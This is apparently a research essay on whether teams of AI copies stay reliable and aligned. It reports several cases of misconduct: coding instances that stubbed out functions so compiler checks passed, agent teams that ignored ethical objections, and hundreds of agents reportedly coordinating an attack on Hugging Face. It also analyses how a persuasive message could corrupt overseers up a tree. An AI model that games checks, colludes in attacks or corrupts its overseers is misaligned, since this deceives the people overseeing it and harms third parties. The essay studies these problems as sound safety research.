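A smaller context window or less time to think makes a model more like Hugh, whose abilities are normal but whose day is short, though neither limit removes what the model learned in training. A smaller model knows less and also reasons and programs less well, so a failure would be harder to explain.

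A test of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano should therefore use a task that requires something no model has learned. A researcher could invent a language, or a branch of mathematics with its own definitions and theorems, and spread it over a 500-page textbook. The workers would have to solve the hardest exercise, each with a context window that holds ten pages. No worker could recall the answer from training or read enough to become an expert.

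Existing studies cover parts of this design. Sandlund restricted everyone but kept the window at one size and taught the task splits. Zhang and colleagues varied the depth but left the root at full strength. Ferreira kept the workers fixed and varied how they were connected, but deliberately did not study who divides the task. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses the same model as root and helper, but only one level deep. A first attempt could use the two puzzles in *LEAD* (2026), whose length is easy to adjust: Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. These puzzles would test whether the apparatus works, but an invented textbook would be a far better test of whether workers can find an idea that none of them started with.

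## Do errors and wrong aims cancel or spread among copies?

When several copies do the same work and vote, their random errors largely cancel but their shared errors don't, and measurements on language models suggest that copies share many errors. Wrong aims are harder to study. In the most direct experiment so far, teams of one model followed that model's ethical guidelines much less closely than a single instance did, although with a newer model the difference nearly disappeared in two of three settings. These results bear on the preservation claim, that a team stays as reliable and well-intentioned as its workers while it grows.

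### A hundred parts that all have to be right

Suppose a task has 100 parts, a worker gets each part right 99% of the time, and one wrong part spoils the whole. If the mistakes are independent, the team succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 1,000 parts, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. In the list of 70 boards of directors, a wrong name on one board doesn't affect the other 69, but an error in one part of a proof or program usually breaks the whole thing.

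The standard remedy is to give each part to several workers and take the majority answer. Take five independent workers who are each wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

So the vote is wrong about 5.8% of the time, even if wrong workers always agree with one another.

Now suppose that all five workers share a blind spot that causes half of each worker's errors. They are all wrong on 10% of the questions, and on the other 90% each errs independently 11.1% of the time, which keeps the individual error rate at 20%. The majority is now wrong about 11% of the time, nearly twice as often as before. Adding workers hardly helps, because even a thousand would all be wrong on the 10% of questions in the blind spot. If their errors were fully independent, a thousand workers would almost never produce a wrong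 majority.

The same thing happens in the task with 100 parts. If five independent workers vote on each part, the team succeeds 99.9% of the time instead of 37%. If they share half their errors, it succeeds only 61% of the time.

### How often copies make the same mistake

Ferreira measured how far copies of a small model share their errors. His measure is the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the copies err independently and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. In the blind-spot example above, ρ is 0.44. In a vote, N copies are worth roughly

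N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters, which can never exceed 1/ρ. On arithmetic problems, copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.58, so no number of them would be worth more than 1.7 independent voters. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.94 on three kinds of problem, which caps the value of a vote at about 1.2 voters. The larger model was better at arithmetic but also varied its answers less, so voting had less to correct.

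More randomness makes the copies less alike but also less accurate. As Ferreira raised the randomness of the smaller model's output, ρ fell from 0.82 to 0.37. At the most random setting, a single copy got 47% of the problems right and the vote got 63%. Voting helped because wrong answers to arithmetic problems scatter. If four copies out of ten give the right answer and the other six all give different wrong ones, the right answer wins. The formula doesn't account for this and would predict that voting makes such a weak model worse, so the 5.8% figure is too pessimistic for questions with many possible wrong answers.

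Letting the copies talk to one another didn't help. Debate, a shared blackboard and a chain of revisions each got 50% right, compared with 52% for a plain vote that used the same number of tokens. The difference could easily be chance. Both of Ferreira's models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to the models in commercial orchestrators.

An orchestrator could also mix models from different companies, but this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate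 models, even when they came from different companies. Progress in AI may therefore be making models less useful as checks on one another.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a vote can lose when models share errors. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate this effect, because their writers often include a tempting wrong option. But subagents also encounter tempting wrong answers outside exams, such as on an outdated web page that ranks first in every search.

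### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI vendor Lyzr, are far more optimistic in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits a business task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps and gives each step to five workers that run on different companies' models. If the vote is close, the system adds workers, up to thirteen. A single worker gets 5% of the steps wrong. Patel and colleagues say five votes reduce this to 0.11%, and thirteen reduce it to 3.4 errors per million steps, a well-known quality standard in manufacturing.

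According to an appendix, these figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", the voting calculation above, so they seem to be calculated by assuming independent errors rather than counted from observed mistakes. The last figure is wrong even under that assumption, because thirteen independent votes would give about one error per million.

Patel and colleagues also provide a bound for workers whose errors are correlated. If p is the error rate of one worker, then

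error of the vote ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error with independent workers) + ρ × p

They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. The last term of their bound alone is then 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the figure they claim. For workers on the same model, they report a correlation of 0.42, or 0.18 with more random output, which gives bounds of about 2.1% and 0.9%. They also say that eleven workers could meet the standard even with a correlation of 0.99. Their own bound guarantees that standard, even for thirteen workers, only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

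An error rate of 0.4% would still be a large improvement on 5%, but the improvement comes from removing random errors. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the workers share.

One run gives good evidence that shared errors can be extremely rare. Meyerson and colleagues' system made 1,048,575 moves in Towers of Hanoi, with copies of one small model voting on the moves. If most of the copies had made the same mistake at any position, the run would have failed, but this never happened. This supports the hope behind factored cognition that very small tasks leave little room for blind spots. However, each copy had the strategy in its prompt, so the run provides no evidence about blind spots in choosing how to split a task.

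### Hugh's blind spots and a model's

HCH also copies one mind, so shared blind spots affect both designs. The problem is worse for HCH under Christiano's strict definition, because the same question always gets the same answer. Asking a question five times is like running a model five times with the randomness turned off, where Ferreira found a correlation of exactly 1.

Hugh can get around some of this by asking different questions. He can have one copy argue for a conclusion and another argue against it, while a third solves the problem by another method without seeing either argument. This should catch many slips, but it won't catch a mistake that comes from something Hugh has never thought of.

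Errors cancel much better in a group of different people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from three companies, including OpenAI's now dated GPT-4o. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. HCH lacks this advantage, since copies of Hugh presumably have far more in common than strangers do.

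The two designs have different blind spots. Hugh may trust a confident writer too easily or stick to the first number he saw. A model may repeat an error that was common in its training text, even in a field that Hugh knows well. People have long experience of human error and many institutions to catch it, such as double-entry bookkeeping and peer review, and Hugh's friends could probably list his worst habits. But a model's blind spots are easier to measure, because researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times and wipe its memory in between, which they can't do with Hugh. The next version of the model may have different blind spots, though.

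An orchestrator's error rate therefore isn't an estimate of Hugh's. The same arithmetic still applies, though, and shows how much harm a shared blind spot does once someone knows how common it is.

### A message that turns its reader

In the account of amplification mentioned earlier, Saunders describes a worse problem than mistakes by a worker who is trying to help. In trees where people read whole messages, some input might lead an overseer to try to sabotage the system. The input could be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or the human equivalent of an image altered to fool a classifier.

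A copy can think of the argument by chance while working on something else, or an adversary can hide it in the original question. The corrupted overseer can then put the same argument into its answers to the person above and its subquestions to the copies below. Since everyone in the tree is Hugh, an argument that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt the others.

A large enough tree will probably contain at least one corrupted person, even if corruption is very rare. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupted, a ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people has a 67% chance of containing at least one. But a corrupted person at the bottom does little harm if nobody above them is fooled.

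A simple model shows when the corruption dies out. Let c be the chance that a worker becomes corrupted without any help from below, s the chance that a corrupted answer corrupts the overseer who reads it, and b the number of answers each overseer reads. If qₖ is the chance that a worker with k levels below is corrupted, then as long as these chances are small,

qₖ₊₁ ≈ c + b × s × qₖ

The risk levels off as the tree gets deeper if b × s is less than 1, but multiplies at every level if b × s is greater than 1. With ten helpers each, the threshold is s = 10%.

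If c is one in a million and a corrupted answer succeeds 5% of the time, the person at the top of a ten-level tree has about a two-in-a-million risk of being corrupted. If it succeeds half the time, the risk grows about fivefold with each level until it becomes large, and the person at the top is corrupted in about 88% of runs. In real trees, s would vary more from one argument to another, because identical people tend to fall for the same things. An argument that works on one Hugh may well have an s near 1, and most others an s near 0.

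Low-bandwidth amplification limits overseers to a small set of short messages, which is meant to bring both c and s close to zero. In the discussion of Saunders's account, one participant suggested first using a high-bandwidth tree to design a safe low-bandwidth overseer, which would then do the dangerous work. A tree of 10¹⁵ people might be big enough to design the overseer and still avoid corruption, even if a tree of 10²⁰ could not. The objection was that a corrupted tree could build an attack into its design that corrupts the people who check it. The plan therefore depends on how large a tree can safely get, which nobody knows.

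Orchestrators have too few layers to show whether corruption spreads through a deep tree of copies. Claude Code allows three layers, so corruption can move up at most three steps. Even if each instance had ten subagents, and each corrupted subagent had a 50% chance of corrupting the instance above it, a one-in-a-million risk per instance would grow to only about 156 in a million at the top. A clean record in such products is therefore weak evidence about a tree with ten levels.

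Errors and wrong aims may spread differently when agents can communicate outside their tree. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The event shows that a harmful project can gain support among instances, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. To measure how much contact between the agents contributed, researchers would have to compare them with an equal number of agents that had the same tasks but no contact with each other.

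### Answers that win because they travel well

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a problem that can arise even when everyone involved means well. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, then give an argument. If the argument is gripping enough, each overseer passes it up to the next, whether or not X is true.

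In an extreme case, each overseer passes on only the most gripping of ten answers, and the overseer one level up chooses from ten such winners. After nine such choices, the person at the top of a ten-level tree receives the most gripping of a billion answers, so the output of the whole tree is a message that only one copy in a billion would write. Wentworth adds that people tend to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, and answers without that evidence spread better.

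Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought that Wentworth relied too much on experience with human institutions. Dai said that economic theories of why firms and markets waste resources mostly assume that people want different things. Hugh's copies all want the same thing, and the tree gives them unlimited free labour, so Dai asked why that would not be enough. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He also argued that selection among messages happens regardless of anyone's intentions.

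Wentworth seems right that a shared goal removes the motive to lie, but some false answers will still be more memorable than true ones. The supply of extra copies is a better reply, because an overseer can start new ones to check every urgent claim before passing it on. This works if the checks reject false claims more often than true ones. One participant suggested putting the people in a science laboratory, so that they could test many of their subanswers by experiment. A failed test would then stop a false claim about chemistry, however exciting it was. But the only available check on a claim about what people ought to value is another copy of Hugh, who may find the argument just as convincing.

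Someone else asked what would happen if the tree devoted 90% or even 99% of its work to supervising itself, a level that HCH could sustain but no human organisation could. Wentworth objected that HCH would also have to work out how to do the supervising, which he thought was about as hard as the alignment problem.

Answers can also spread without being gripping. Ferreira describes a model in which copies repeatedly see samples of one another's answers. One copy makes an arbitrary choice, its neighbours treat it as evidence, and the group can end up unanimous on an answer that no copy had any reason to believe. Strong evidence for one answer prevents this. Agreement among copies that worked separately is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among copies that saw one another's answers.

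### Honest parts of a misdirected whole

A team can go wrong even if every worker is honest and no message misleads anyone. Suppose an overseer splits the question "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best by those values?" The team is then optimising a model of the user, which may be wrong even if both workers do their jobs well. For this reason, Saunders says that the split isn't corrigible.

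For example, a woman asks for help with an overbooked week. One copy studies her calendar and concludes that she cares most about her career. A second copy, given only that conclusion, cancels her visit to her father. A single assistant that had read her whole message might have noticed that she sounded worried about him.

The better the second worker is at searching for plans, the more the first worker's mistakes matter. Suppose the errors in the estimated value of each plan are as large as the real differences between plans, and both follow a bell curve. Then, on average, half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is error, though the plan may still be good. It is more dangerous if the estimates leave out something valuable altogether, because a thorough search will sacrifice it for any small gain elsewhere.

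One reader of Saunders's account asked what else a helper could do, since all help depends on some guess about what the other person wants. The question is fair, because a single agent guesses too, just less explicitly. One proposed answer is to impose hard limits on what the system may do, however good an action looks. The overseer could also choose different subquestions, such as "What has she told us?", "Which of these plans might she object to?" and "Should we ask her first?", which would give the person being helped a chance to correct the guess before anyone acts on it. But the overseer has to recognise that the obvious way to split the question is dangerous. Saunders concludes that corrigibility requires overseers to understand some ideas from AI safety, which goodwill alone doesn't supply.

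Something similar happens in practice. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams, all running on Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of the tasks were to give business advice in situations where US agencies had taken action against real companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had once pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the false articles drew more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

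The teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics score measured how closely an answer followed Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude. In a sample of 74 business proposals, an AI grader gave the single agents an average of 0.85 out of 1 and the teams 0.42. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38. Single agents refused more tasks, but about 78% of the difference in ethics scores remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals.

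The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering ethics, because their instructions didn't mention it. Agents with broader roles emailed objections, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that would maximise misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the request without comment.

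This is the strongest evidence so far against the preservation claim, but the result doesn't hold for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, it stayed at 0.14, even though Opus 4.5 was more careful both alone and in a team. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed little difference, but its single agents already had low scores. Better agents can therefore make a team better, sometimes much better, but they don't yet do so reliably.

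The study also measures something slightly different from what Christiano cares about. A client who asks for profit and gets a ruthless plan has roughly what it asked for, so the team may still be trying to do what its user wants, in Christiano's sense. A corrigible adviser, though, would at least warn the client about the lawsuits. More generally, the study found that splitting a task can lose a requirement, and this applies to the user's wishes as much as to Anthropic's guidelines.

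In HCH, Hugh could try to prevent this by writing the requirement into every subquestion and asking a few copies to look only for ethical problems. This might work, but Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap. Their teams had between 3 and 16 members with assigned roles, and the gap did not depend strongly on how a team was organised. Nobody has done the same comparison on a tree several levels deep, where the requirement would have to be passed down through many rounds of splitting.

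### What the records of orchestrators can reveal

Orchestrators are well suited to measuring how mistakes add up because developers can save every instruction and report. A researcher can then rerun one subtask a hundred times and count how often the instances give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a smaller version of this method, with five samples from each model on each question. Comparing the error rate of the parts with that of the finished product would show how much voting and checking reduce errors. Both measurements need tasks with known answers.

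Ordinary records are less useful for studying how corruption spreads, because nobody knows in advance which reports are misleading. A researcher can instead have one subagent return a persuasive false report in each of a hundred runs. The share of runs in which the orchestrator accepts the report estimates s for that model and that kind of report. Repeating this with more layers would test whether the risk starts to multiply once s exceeds 1/b. The same threshold applies to people, but the measured value of s doesn't, because Hugh may be unaffected by a string of characters that derails a model and terrified by a threat that doesn't affect the model.

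The same method works for Wentworth's worry. The researcher can give subagents a mixture of dull true findings and striking false ones, then count which of them reach the final report. If the striking ones become more common with each layer, the team is selecting for them. For lost requirements, the right comparison is Shen and colleagues', which runs the same model alone and in a team on the same task. From a team's record alone, a researcher can see where a requirement disappeared, but not whether a single agent would have kept it.

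Someone also has to read the records. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the three investigators of the July attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, though it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The investigators didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

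## Can a weaker overseer train and judge a stronger model this way?

The investigators of the July attack had to judge a record too long to read, with help from a model that might have misled them. The supervision claim is that people can train a model stronger than themselves this way, with no external grader. The most direct test is still from 2018, when Christiano and colleagues used the method successfully on five small computing problems, with a program as the overseer. Running an orchestrator doesn't test the claim because no model is trained on the run. The best-documented orchestrator that a company did train learned largely from results that a rule could check.

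### How an overseer's choices become the goal

In the transit example from Christiano and colleagues, a developer could train a model to imitate human judgements of the two designs, but those judgements may be poor. Training it to predict long-term results would be slow, because each data point takes ten years. Using a quick stand-in such as reported satisfaction is risky, because a system that maximises it may deceive people or manipulate them into giving high ratings.

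In amplification, H's questions about usefulness, cost and risks each split into smaller questions. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of passengers each design serves and how often the system breaks down. Cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption during the work. Most of these questions have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet. But one branch concerns how to weigh costs now against costs later. For that, H can look up the interest rate on public debt but not "our intrinsic time preferences".

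Suppose the copies report that design A costs €400 million more than design B and saves passengers 20 million hours over its lifetime. An H who values an hour at €15 puts the saving at €300 million and chooses B, while an H who values it at €25 puts the saving at €500 million and chooses A. The choice can also depend on the discount rate. A €100 million repair bill due in 30 years counts as €55 million today at 2%, but €13 million at 7%.

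Both versions of H read the same reports but would give X different training answers, which is how X can learn what an hour is worth without any example that states it. Christiano and colleagues point out that if an external measure of quality existed, H would not need to propose the split, because an AI could search for the predictor that scored best.

X also learns H's omissions. If H never asks about noise, the composite's answers ignore noise, and so will X's. X's answers will also ignore any requirement that a team of honest copies loses while splitting a task.

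This makes the claim hard to test. An experimenter can't mark "choose A" right or wrong without adopting somebody's values, so the existing experiments use questions with known answers. These experiments can show whether a weak overseer passes on skill, but they provide much less evidence about whether it passes on a goal.

### Five problems and a program in H's place

In 2018, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for H. It was programmed to split each problem but could only look up single facts, while X read the whole input, such as a complete map of a network.

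| Problem | Question | What H can look up | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repetitions of the same shuffle? | The result of one shuffle | Two runs of half as many shuffles, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | One definition, or one value of the function | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then apply the function | 6,000 |
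| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | A random neighbour of x, or the label of x if it has one | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | The value for one input | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
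| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | A random neighbour of x, or whether a link exists | Find the first stop, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

X started untrained. The input size began at 8 and increased, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training set. Those answers came from the composite, so this rule measured agreement with the overseer and required no answer key.

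For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification solved the same problems with "at worst a modest slowdown" and a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of calls to H, roughly a thousandth of the number of labels. X still learned from at least as many examples, but H′, the model that imitates how H splits questions, generated most of them, so only the demand on the overseer shrank. If H were a person who needed a minute per call, 7,000 calls would take about three working weeks, while ten million labels at the same speed would take about 80 years of full-time work.

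Permutation powering shows how the training answers arise. In one example, a shuffle sends item 1 to place 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1. To find where item 1 lands after 13 shuffles, H uses the fact that 13 = 6 + 6 + 1 and proceeds as follows.

1. H asks X where item 1 lands after 6 shuffles, and X answers 3.
2. H asks X where an item in place 3 lands after 6 more, and X answers 5.
3. H looks up where one shuffle sends 5, finds 2, and gives 2 as the final answer.

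X then trains on the question about 13 shuffles with the answer 2. It could answer the questions about 6 shuffles because it had learned to do so from an earlier composite, which split the 6 shuffles into 3 + 3.

Had X wrongly answered 7 in the first step, the rest would have gone wrong even without another mistake. Six shuffles take 7 to 1, one more takes 1 to 3, and X would have trained on the answer 3. Such errors could build up. Going from 2 or 3 shuffles to as many as 63 takes five levels, and each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If X copied every level with 99% accuracy and never improved, its accuracy at the top would be

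0.99³¹ ≈ 73%

With 99.9% accuracy at each level, it would be 97%. Christiano and colleagues found that the composite was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down. But X kept training on the easier levels while it learned the harder ones. A few stray wrong answers also probably have little effect on a network that has learned how shuffles combine.

Shortest path is the more interesting problem for this claim because H's questions don't get smaller. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that each suggestion is next to x, asks X which is closer to y, and keeps that one. This might never finish as a recursive program, which worried readers of the first HCH post, but as a training method it starts from random guesses and gradually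 replaces worse answers with better ones. H can't find a route through the network, but it can reject a stop that isn't next to x. When the answers contradict one another, it returns a question mark instead of a guess.

So the overseer trained a model far better than itself, without an answer key for the full questions. But the conditions were very favourable. Every fact that H looked up was correct, while a real overseer might look up a company's misleading cost estimate. H also started with a correct way to split up the questions, and people might not find one for a real task. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the messy splits that people would make.

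Two further conditions matter for judging a strong model. X learned by imitation, so it gained nothing from fooling H. Christiano and colleagues expect many real applications to use the composite's judgement as a reward instead, and a model that maximises a reward benefits from any wrong answer H approves. X also began as a blank network, so it never knew anything relevant that H and its helpers didn't, whereas a current language model already knows a great deal before oversight begins.

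### What running an orchestrator leaves out

Running an orchestrator involves no distillation, so it can't show what a model would learn from the team's judgement. The overseer is also usually at least as strong as its workers.

Companies may train later models on saved runs, but outsiders can't easily tell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, found that the public material on Codex and Claude Code doesn't disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models to coordinate.

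The published successes also tend to have an external grader. One of the most impressive is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and that Claude Code depends on, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used teams of Claude instances to translate it in May 2026 and described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

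The original code had 535,496 lines of Zig. About 50 dynamic workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 instances at a time, and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. For each piece of code, one instance wrote the translation, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows because Sumner thinks whoever wrote the code is inclined to accept it.

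This resembles a team judging work that no person could read in full, except that Bun already had a large test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged. They check Bun's behaviour, for example whether it returns the expected result, crashes or leaks memory. On Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and he made sure the tests were really running.

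The project's history shows roughly how the reviewers would have done alone. When the first version of all the code was finished, two reviewers had checked every line and, in Sumner's words, "absolutely none of it worked yet". This was partly because he had forbidden the instances to compile anything at that stage. After they had fixed the compiler errors and worked through the tests on his machine, the first full run on the test servers still failed in 972 test files, about 23% of the total. One bug can break many tests, and some failures may have come from the servers, so this isn't the reviewers' error rate. But an external grader did find many faults in code the team had approved.

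External graders can also pass bad work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some instances replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner read the output and noticed long comments excusing the workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The instances stopped doing this within hours. Sumner had caught a problem that the compiler missed, and by writing his judgement into the reviewers' instructions, he applied it to far more code than he could read. This episode is the closest in the Bun project to what the supervision claim describes.

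The tests also missed some bugs. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the translation contained a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit, though evidently no test did. The port has held up in use, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code in July. The port is good evidence that a team of copies can do an enormous job when more than a million checks define success.

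### Orchestrators that learn from a reward

Some developers do train their orchestrators. Chenchen Zhang considers Moonshot's system, whose orchestrator learns while its subagents stay fixed, the clearest public case. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the reward, which has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because early in training it tends to do everything itself. That term alone would encourage it to start many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the last term remains.

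The Kimi Team kept the subagents fixed because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent did. The orchestrator treats their reports as facts about its surroundings, much like a web page. It trained with small subagents before larger ones. The orchestrator learns to coordinate the team, as H′ does in the 2018 design, but H′ learns by copying how H splits questions, while the orchestrator keeps whatever way of splitting raises the score.

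On BrowseComp, K2.5 answered 60.6% of the questions as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. Most of the gain doesn't seem to need a team, because a single agent that discarded its accumulated context reached 74.9%.

The supervision claim depends on what determines the performance score. For tasks with checkable solutions, which the Kimi Team says include agentic work, a fixed rule compares the outcome with the correct one. This makes the training similar to *expert iteration*, the kind of method behind AlphaZero, because in both cases the goal comes from outside the model. The match isn't exact, since Kimi's orchestrator learns from scores instead of imitating the results of a search.

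Some of the reward comes from language models, however. The Kimi Team uses them to grade open-ended work on criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and how attractive the result looks. It also adds their grades to the checked rewards for coding and search agents, and uses several sets of criteria so that the model can't easily exploit one of them. For some artificial visual puzzles, the previous model, Kimi K2, gives the feedback, so an older and presumably weaker model is helping to train a stronger one. But its verdicts are mixed with many checked results, so we can't tell from the finished model's scores what those verdicts would have achieved alone.

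An orchestrator also has to judge without an answer key at the end of a run, when it decides whether its team's answer is good enough to stop. None of the 84 works that Chenchen Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly used reinforcement learning to train this decision.

The name "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA, can obscure this difference. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, uses it for any cycle in which developers spend more computation to get better answers from a model, then train the next model to reach those answers with less. The extra computation may go to longer thinking, many parallel copies or selecting the best results. By this definition, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, is an example. *AI 2027* notes that early versions worked on mathematics and code because they often relied on a "ground truth signal". In its fictional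 2027, models become good enough at judging subjective work that developers can use the cycle for other tasks.

That step assumes much of the supervision claim, which still has to be established. The judges in the scenario are also frontier models, and no weaker overseer supervises them. People who say IDA already works may well be right about cycles with an answer key, but that isn't evidence that it works without one.

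### Experiments with a weaker judge

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People judged each step without having read the book, because they could compare a summary with the shorter texts it was based on. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. This was real supervision, done with a model's help and without an answer key. But the judges were weak only because they lacked time, and any of them could have written a better summary than GPT-3 after reading the book.

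Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, wanted a judge with less ability than the model. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which first appeared in 2023, a small model plays the human. The researchers train it on correct answers, let it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a much larger model on those labels. They also train the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that weak supervision recovers:

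gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only imitated its supervisor would also be right 60% of the time and recover none of the gap.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 collections of language tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%.

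The successes probably occurred because a large model already understands the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. This is encouraging for the supervision claim, because an overseer may not need to know what the model knows. But the weakest result was on human preferences, where an overseer most needs to pass on a goal.

As a remedy, Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when the supervisor disagrees. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Letting the better-informed model overrule the label makes sense for questions of fact, but it is a problem for values. In the transit example, a student confident that an hour is worth €15 would overrule H, who values it at €25, even though the goal was to match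 H's view.

These models are now several generations old. The experiment also doesn't test a team, since the weak supervisor labels each example alone. In a version of the experiment that used chess, each model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained the next, and this worked better than a single large jump. Like iterated amplification, this method takes small steps, but no supervisor splits a question or asks the stronger model for help.

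*Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the opposite gap, in which a model with 7 billion parameters directs stronger ones. The smaller model writes a short program that sets what to ask a model such as GPT-4o-mini, how often to ask and how to combine the replies. After running the program on practice problems, it receives the accuracy and some of the wrong answers, paired with the correct ones. It then writes a revised version, repeating this cycle ten times in all. In training, it earns a reward of 1 for a version that beats every earlier one, 0.5 for a version that beats only the one just before it, and 0 otherwise.

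The small model directed GPT-4o-mini well. On a set of arithmetic problems with awkward numbers, GPT-4o-mini got 39.5% right with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 76.6% with the small model's programs. Training GPT-4o-mini directly on the practice answers raised its arithmetic score only to 41.2%. On graduate-level science questions, which the small model wasn't trained on, its programs raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 36.7% to 45.9%.

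This is good evidence that a director can be less able than its workers, but not that it can judge them. Nie and colleagues judged the work against the correct answers in every round, even on the new tasks. They also trained the weak model and left the strong one unchanged.

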